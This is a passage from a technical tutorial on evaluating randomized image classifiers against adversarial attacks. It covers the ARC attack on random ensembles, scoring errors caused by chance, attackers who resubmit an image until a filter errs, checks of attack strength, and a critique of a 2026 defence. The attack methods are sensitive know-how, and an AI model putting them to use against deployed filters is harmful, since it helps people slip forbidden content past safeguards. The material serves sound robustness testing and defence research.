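A random start can solve this example with cross-entropy, because the average loss grows on both sides of zero, but it doesn't solve the problem in general. Suppose the perturbation has two coordinates and an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.1, and the two models score $0.08 + \epsilon_1$ and $0.08 + \epsilon_2$. Following the average gradient leads to (−0.071, −0.071), where both scores are still about 0.009, so the system never makes a mistake. The perturbation (−0.1, 0) lowers the first score to −0.02 and fools the system half the time. More random starts don't help, because the average loss is highest at (−0.071, −0.071).

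Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, prove that PGD with the average gradient can miss a successful perturbation in this way, and propose an attack called ARC. It works through the models one at a time:

1. Order the models by how often the system uses them, starting with the most frequent.
2. Approximate the next model by a linear one at the current image. This gives the shortest perturbation that would fool it, and its direction.
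3. Mix this direction into the current perturbation and rescale the result to the full budget. The direction gets enough weight for the mixture to fool the linear approximation, if any allowed perturbation can.
4. Compute the expected accuracy over all the models. Keep the mixture only if accuracy has not risen.

In the example with two coordinates, ARC first finds (−0.1, 0), which fools the first model. The mixture for the second model is about (−0.024, −0.097), which fools the second model but no longer the first. Each perturbation makes the system err in half its runs. With neural networks, ARC repeats the procedure in many small steps and computes new linear approximations at each step. For linear models with two classes, Dbouk and Shanbhag prove that ARC always finds a successful perturbation if one exists and all the models classify the original correctly, but they don't prove that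 it finds the most damaging one.

ARC was tested on a defence with two networks, an ordinary adversarially trained network and a second network trained on examples that fool the first. The table gives accuracy under $\ell_\infty$ attacks. Both attacks on the pair used exact averages over the two networks, so sampling error can't explain the gap.

| Dataset and budget | First network alone, PGD | Random pair, average gradient | Random pair, ARC |
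|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers), 8/255 | 53.6% | 66.0% | 52.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 45.7% | 61.1% | 40.7% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 22.3% | 33.4% | 17.5% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 24.3% | 35.9% | 19.5% |

On CIFAR-10, the random pair of networks seemed to gain about 15 points of accuracy when the attack used the average gradient. Under ARC, the pair was five points less accurate than its first network alone. Always using the first network gave the best accuracy under ARC in these tests, so adding the second network and choosing between them at random only lowered accuracy.

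The gap was larger for three networks trained with DVERGE, a method that makes each network vulnerable to different perturbations. Each network withstood about 87% of the attacks aimed at the others but none aimed at itself. An attack on one network would therefore leave the random system at about 58% accuracy. An attack using the average gradient reduced accuracy to 43.4%, and ARC reduced it to 14.9%. DVERGE had made the networks' gradients point in different directions, which weakens an averaged attack more than it protects the system.

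PGD with ten random restarts left 63.0% accuracy on the CIFAR-10 pair, compared with 61.1% for a single run from the original image. Dbouk and Shanbhag note that the restart procedure keeps the perturbation with the highest average loss, which may not cause the most errors. A tester who uses restarts against a randomly chosen model should instead keep the perturbation with the highest expected share of wrong answers.

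ARC needs a list of all the models and their probabilities, and several gradients from each model at every step. When there are many classes, Dbouk and Shanbhag consider only the four closest wrong ones, which made the attack about 14 times faster on CIFAR-100 without weakening it. A Bayesian network has no such list of models. A tester could draw ten networks from it, run ARC on them and measure the errors on fresh draws, but the proof wouldn't apply. A simpler check is to attack several single draws separately, test each perturbation on many fresh draws, and see whether any beats the averaged attack.

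## Scoring the attack and checking its strength

If a stochastic classifier mislabels an unperturbed image in 2% of its runs, 100 runs will include at least one error with probability $1-0.98^{100} \approx 87\%$. The averaged-max risk counts an image as an error if any of its copies is misclassified. On a set of such images, PGD_U with 100 copies would therefore appear to succeed against about 87% of them even if its perturbations did nothing. Careless scoring or a weak attack can also hide real weaknesses, so a tester has to check both the scoring and the attack's strength.

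### How chance errors distort the count

*Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing* (Addepalli, Jain and colleagues, 2023) describes this problem in a classifier that adds Gaussian noise to its internal features. The classifier takes a vote over 100 draws and rejects the image if no class gets more than 32 votes. The paper notes that after enough repetitions the classifier is likely to reject even a clean image at least once. It puts the probability of a wrong answer at 0.0045 for images counted as correct. Taken at face value, this means that ten restarts, each scored with new noise, could produce a chance error on about 4% of those images, and 100 repetitions on about 36%.

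To fix this, they draw one set of noise vectors and use it for every attack in a series on the same image. The classifier is then deterministic within the series, so any change in its prediction must come from the perturbation. The result still depends on the chosen vectors, so the test is worth repeating with a few other sets.

Chance errors can also make a classifier look too strong, because even AutoAttack's version for stochastic classifiers stops attacking an image at the first wrong answer. Suppose its first attack finds a perturbation that fools the classifier in 10% of runs and happens to do so when the program checks it. The program keeps that perturbation, although the next attack might have found one that works in 80% of runs. When the tester classifies the kept image again, the answer is correct 90% of the time.

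*Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (Liu, Liu et al., 2024) identified this flaw and corrected it by running each candidate 20 times and keeping the one with the lowest accuracy. The table shows the accuracy of three diffusion purifiers on CIFAR-10 under $\ell_\infty$ attacks. DDPM and DDIM are two ways of running the denoising process.

| Purifier | AutoAttack, one run per candidate | AutoAttack, 20 runs per candidate | PGD, 20 steps, $K=10$ |
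|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 62.11% | 56.25% | 55.96% |
| DDPM | 57.81% | 46.88% | 48.63% |
| DDIM | 50.20% | 40.62% | 44.73% |

The correction lowered accuracy by 6 to 11 points without any change to the attacks themselves.

Running every candidate 20 times to choose the best one introduces a smaller error if the tester also reports the result from those same 20 runs. Suppose an attack produces 100 candidates, each of which fools the classifier in 10% of runs. The most successful candidate will fool it in about six of its 20 runs on average, an apparent error rate of 30%. In 20 new runs, that candidate would succeed about twice.

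### Fresh draws and a clean baseline

A tester can avoid both errors by choosing the perturbed copy with one set of model draws and scoring it with another. The unattacked image should go through the same steps.

```
Given:  image x with correct label y
        z_0, ..., z_n, the attack's result and its noisy copies
        A selection runs per copy, B scoring runs

1. Select    Classify every z_j A times with fresh model draws.
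             Keep the copy with the most errors.
2. Score     Classify that copy B times with new draws.
             e = share of wrong answers
3. Baseline  Repeat steps 1 and 2 with x itself and n copies of x
             that carry the same kind of noise but no attack.
             e_0 = share of wrong answers
4. Report    the averages of e, e_0 and e - e_0 over all images,
             each with a confidence interval
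```

This procedure measures how often the best copy works. To measure the averaged risk, the tester skips the selection and classifies every copy once with a fresh draw.

Scoring takes 620 predictions per image with 20 noisy copies, ten selection runs and 100 scoring runs, and half of those predictions are for the baseline. If each prediction averages many runs of the model, scoring can take longer than the attack.

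The baseline shows how much of the error rate the attack has caused. Suppose an attack raises the error rate on each image from 2% to 5%. The averages show this directly, but the share of images with at least one failure in 100 runs rises from 87% to 99.4%, which looks like near-total failure with or without the attack. On a single image, 100 runs with the attack and 100 without it are too few to distinguish the two rates reliably, because the standard error of the difference is 2.6 percentage points. Over 2,000 such images, it falls to 0.06 points. Error rates usually vary more between images than in this example, so the interval should again come from the spread between images, in this case the spread of $e - e_0$.

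*On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples* (2018) also measures success rates rather than counts, because a randomised classifier has no fixed set of adversarial examples. It calls a defence effective if that defence substantially lowers the attack's success rate or forces the attacker to use a larger perturbation to reach the same rate. It also counts several nearly identical successes as one, so 100 successful copies from PGD_U would count as one adversarial example.

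### One prediction or a vote over many

A tester can score a single run of the model or an average over many runs. Yuezhang and Wei write that how best to treat randomness in robustness tests is still debated, and this choice is a large part of the disagreement.

Hill, Mitchell and Zhu (2020), in *Stochastic Security*, argue for scoring an attack on the classifier's average output over many runs. Their defence cleans an image with 1,500 small random steps, guided by a network that scores how natural the image looks, and then passes it to an ordinary classifier. They define the classifier's true answer as the class with the highest expected logit over all possible runs, so the answer is deterministic. Earlier evaluations had used either one run or about as many as the attack averaged over, typically 10 to 30. Hill and colleagues found many images whose label varied when they averaged about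 ten runs but was consistently correct with about 150. An evaluation that averages too few runs can therefore count an unlucky sample as a successful attack.

A calculation shows why so many runs can be necessary. Suppose the correct class's lead is normally distributed across runs, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 2.

| Runs averaged | Standard deviation of the average lead | Probability of a wrong label |
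|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 40% |
| 10 | 0.63 | 21% |
| 30 | 0.37 | 9% |
| 150 | 0.16 | 0.1% |

A tester who averages ten runs and checks the label after each of 50 attack steps would almost certainly record a false success. Averaging 150 runs still leaves about a 5% chance of one. The number of runs needed grows with the square of the ratio of the standard deviation to the lead, so an image with an average lead of 0.1 would need 25 times as many. The 150-run figure is therefore specific to one defence.

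Gao and colleagues choose the number of runs according to how much the model varies. They regard one run as enough for most defences with few possible random choices, and mention 30 for random cropping and 500 or more for defences with a very large range of choices. They always used 500 in their main experiments. They return the most frequent label across the runs, but a system can also average the logits, or accept an answer only if all runs agree. Requiring agreement is very strict, because if each run is independently correct with probability 0.99, 100 runs are all correct only 37% of the time.

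The score should be based on the same number of runs per prediction as the deployed system uses. Averaging 150 runs of Hill and colleagues' defence takes 225,000 cleaning steps per prediction. If an operator has only enough computing power for one run, the error rate of the 150-run average doesn't describe the deployed system. A single-run score, however, understates the robustness of a system that does average. Averaging is still not a defence in itself. According to *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness testing, Kassis and colleagues found that testing diffusion purifiers with flawed gradients and a single purification per image had inflated their measured robustness, and that the robustness of versions with a majority vote also collapsed.

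### Attackers who can try again

Hill and colleagues treat a chance error as a flaw in the test, but *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) treats it as something an attacker can exploit. Someone who wants to get one forbidden picture past a filter can submit the same file until the filter makes a mistake. They need no gradients or knowledge of the model, only the label it returns.

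A deterministic classifier and a random one can both be correct on 98% of single tries. Suppose the deterministic one always errs on the same 2% of images, while the random one errs on each image in 2% of its runs. After 100 tries per image, the deterministic classifier has failed on 2% of the images and the random one on about 87%. That 87% is the correct measure of the risk for a filter that allows 100 free attempts, although in the opening example it was a false measure of the perturbation's effect.

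Lucas and colleagues tested this on randomised smoothing. They classified 100,000 noisy copies of each CIFAR-10 test image, split the answers into groups of different sizes and took the vote within each group. A deterministic version used the same noise for every prediction. Against repeated tries, the random version was less accurate than the deterministic one at every group size tested, including the 100 copies used in the original defence. Voting removes nearly all chance errors on clear images but not on borderline ones. If there are two classes and a single run is wrong 45% of the time, a vote over 101 runs is wrong about 16% of the time, and the chance of at least one error in ten such votes is about 82%.

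The number of tries in the score should match the number the real system allows, which may be unrelated to the $n$ chosen for PGD_U. An operator can lower that number by limiting submissions or by reusing the first answer when someone resubmits the same file. Reusing answers is weak protection if the attacker can alter a few pixels slightly and submit the image as new, which PGD_U imitates with its noisy copies.

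| Situation | Suitable score |
|---|---|
| The attacker has one try | Error rate of one prediction, made as the deployed system makes it, on fresh draws |
| The attacker has $N$ tries | Probability of at least one error in $N$ predictions, with and without the perturbation |
| The system uses fixed or predictable randomness | Error rate of the deterministic version, attacked with the same draws |
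| A researcher wants to know whether a perturbation changes the ideal vote | Error rate of a vote with enough draws to be stable |

### Signs that the attack is too weak

A weak attack can overstate a classifier's robustness even when it is scored correctly. The checks below compare an attack with stronger versions of itself or with methods that should do worse.

| Check | What to expect from a sound attack |
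|---|---|
| More steps, more draws $K$ per step, more restarts | The error rate rises and then levels off |
| Larger budgets | Accuracy falls to the level of guessing or below |
| Gradient-free attack | It fools fewer images than the gradient attack |
| Perturbations made for another model (transfer) | They fool fewer images than the gradient attack |
| Frozen randomness | The attack does at least as well as before |
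| Planted adversarial example | The attack finds it |

Raising $K$ can make the attack much stronger. In Liu and colleagues' tests with 20 PGD steps, going from one draw to ten lowered DiffPure's accuracy from 69.04% to 55.96%, and the other three purifiers lost 12 or 13 points. The step size may need to increase too, because averaged gradients work best with larger steps than single draws do. Gao and colleagues therefore tried four step sizes for each combination of $T$ and $K$ and reported the best. A tester who raises $K$ without adjusting the step size may see no gain and wrongly conclude that the attack has reached its limit.

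An error rate that levels off as computation increases doesn't establish that the attack is as strong as it could be. For the feature-noise classifier with its option to reject, Addepalli and colleagues measured 67.89% accuracy on accepted images under 100 steps of PGD, 67.88% with 1,000 steps, and 67.72% with ten restarts. Averaging the gradient over up to 100 draws didn't strengthen the attack either. But a set of six attacks with different losses and step rules lowered the accuracy to 56.16%, so the earlier results had only shown the limit of one loss.

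The budget check has a known accuracy limit when pixel values lie between 0 and 1 and the $\ell_\infty$ budget is 0.5. An attacker can then turn every image into the same uniform grey, so with ten equally common classes, no classifier can be right more than 10% of the time. If an attack leaves a higher accuracy at this budget, it is weaker than turning every image grey, which requires no search.

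Gradient-free and transfer attacks don't need the tested model's gradient, so if either does better than PGD, the gradient is misleading. Randomness also disturbs gradient-free attacks, because the scores they compare change from one query to the next. They should therefore average scores over repeated queries too, as Dashtbani and colleagues did when they ran the Square attack with up to 100 queries per step.

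#### Freezing the randomness

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommends fixing one random draw and attacking the resulting deterministic model. If the attack fails even then, it probably contains a mistake. Once the attack works, the tester can gradually restore the randomness and watch the success rate fall.

Lucas and colleagues did this with DiffPure by cycling through a fixed list of noise patterns. Accuracy under attack was 67% with one pattern, 83% with two and 88% with three, which matched the original random defence. They concluded that most of the robustness came from the deterministic cleaning. But they fixed only the noise added at the beginning, not any that the purifier draws during cleaning. Liu and colleagues separated these two sources. The DDPM purifier kept much of its robustness when the attacker knew only the initial noise, but lost most of it when the attacker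 knew all the noise. The DDIM purifier, which uses only initial noise, lost almost all its robustness when the attacker knew that noise. The 67% that Lucas and colleagues measured may therefore come from noise they left random. A quick way to check that all the noise is frozen is to classify the same image twice and see whether the logits are identical.

A frozen model also allows a search without gradients. Lucas and colleagues pick between one and six directions in the space of images and try the points of a regular grid along them. They then run PGD in the same directions. On an undefended network, a single PGD run fooled the network on 92% of the images where any of their methods succeeded, and the grid did so on 98%. On k-Winners-Take-All, a deterministic defence already known to obscure its gradients, a single PGD run reached only 63% and the grid 95%. With 20 restarts, PGD reached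 91%.

#### Planting an adversarial example

*Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) proposes testing an attack on a classifier for which adversarial inputs are known to exist. The tester replaces the classifier's last layer and trains the new one so that every test image has an input within the perturbation budget that gets a different label. The original attack then has to find such an input. As a control, the tester samples about as many random points within the budget as the attack makes queries. If random points also succeed, the test is too easy to distinguish a good attack from a poor one.

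*Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) applied this test to a published evaluation of a randomised defence and found the original attack too weak. The loss had sharp spikes with the randomness on but was smooth with it off, so the randomness was hindering the attack, not the model itself. An attack that averaged over the randomness then broke the defence.

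### A stochastic defence from 2026

Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026), in *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, report many of these checks for a network of coupled oscillators. Each oscillator starts in a random state and adjusts to its neighbours over several steps. They first train the network to predict one altered view of an image from another, and then to classify, without using attacked images at any stage. On CIFAR-10 with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255 they found:

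| Test | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No attack | 86.81% |
| AutoAttack for stochastic classifiers, $K=20$ | 76.63% |
| PGD, $K=5$, five restarts, 10 steps | 79.80% |
| The same with 20 steps | 77.90% |
| The same with 50 steps | 76.51% |
| The same with 100 steps | 76.10% |
| Square attack (gradient-free) | 81.81% |
| PGD perturbations made for a ResNet-50 | 70.59% |

Some of these results are reassuring about the strength of the attacks. PGD grows stronger with more steps and nearly levels off, and the gradient-free attack is weaker than both gradient attacks. The AutoAttack protocol also reduced the accuracy of a version with four-dimensional oscillators, instead of two-dimensional ones, from 92.06% to 0.03%, so it can follow gradients through this kind of network.

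In the last row, perturbations computed for a different network fooled this one more often than attacks with full access to its weights did. This is a problem because those perturbations lie within the same budget, so a thorough white-box search would have found them or others at least as harmful. The same happens with an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5, where accuracy is 82.11% under 100 steps of PGD and 78.52% under transfer. Habibi and colleagues acknowledge that stronger attacks might lower the accuracy further.

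The headline accuracy of 76.63% therefore overestimates worst-case accuracy, and 70.59% is a better upper limit. Counting an image as misclassified if either AutoAttack or the transfer attack succeeds would lower that limit further, unless both succeed on the same images. If they succeeded on entirely different images, accuracy would be about 60%.

The measured benefit of the predictive training also depends on the attack. Adding it raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 64.98% to 76.63%, a gain of nearly 12 points, but under transfer attacks the gain was only 3.5 points, from 67.05% to 70.59%. Part of the larger gain may have come from the new training making the gradients harder to use.

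The reported uncertainty of ±0.76 points is the spread between five separately trained networks. It doesn't include error from a weak attack, and accuracy under the transfer attack is below the headline figure by about eight times that uncertainty. The AutoAttack version may add to the error. Habibi and colleagues used the public code with its default settings, and if that code still accepted candidates after one wrong answer, it would overstate accuracy here as it did for purifiers. Their comparison figure for DiffPure, 71.29%, comes from the same protocol and is far above DiffPure's accuracy under the longer PGD attack in *ADBM*.

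Randomness is probably not the main reason the attack is weak. A version of the classifier trained with the randomness off reached 76.81% under the same protocol, about the same as the random one. It isn't an exact frozen copy because its training settings differed slightly, but its gradients contain no sampling error, so a larger $K$ couldn't have helped. Better tests would start PGD from the ResNet-50 perturbations, try other losses and raise the budget, which Habibi and colleagues kept fixed.

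### What to report

Stating the threat model clearly can keep a result from being misleading. *Reliability-Guided Adaptive Ensembling for Robust Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) presents a defence that combines several randomly altered views of each image. An attack that averaged its gradient over fresh views exposed the same weakness however the defence combined the views, and the paper limits its robustness claim to attackers who prepare their perturbations on another model.

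A report on PGD_U, IFGSM_U or a similar attack should state:

- what the classifier draws at random, how many runs it combines into one prediction and how, and whether anyone could predict its random seed;
- what the attacker knows and how many tries the attacker has;
- the norm, the budget, the range of pixel values, and whether the noisy copies stay within the ball after clipping;
- the model attacked, the loss, the starting point, the number and size of the steps, $K$, the number of restarts, and any approximation in the gradient;
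- the width of the added noise and $n$, the number of copies;
- how many model draws went into choosing a perturbation, and how many fresh ones into scoring it;
- the error rates without any perturbation, with noise alone, with the plain attack, and with the attack plus noise, including both the averaged and the averaged-max risk;
- the number of images, and which sources of variation the confidence intervals cover;
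- the result of every strength check, including any that did better than the main attack;
- the accuracy that remains when an image counts as fooled if any of the attacks succeeds on fresh draws, next to the same figure for equally many tries without an attack.
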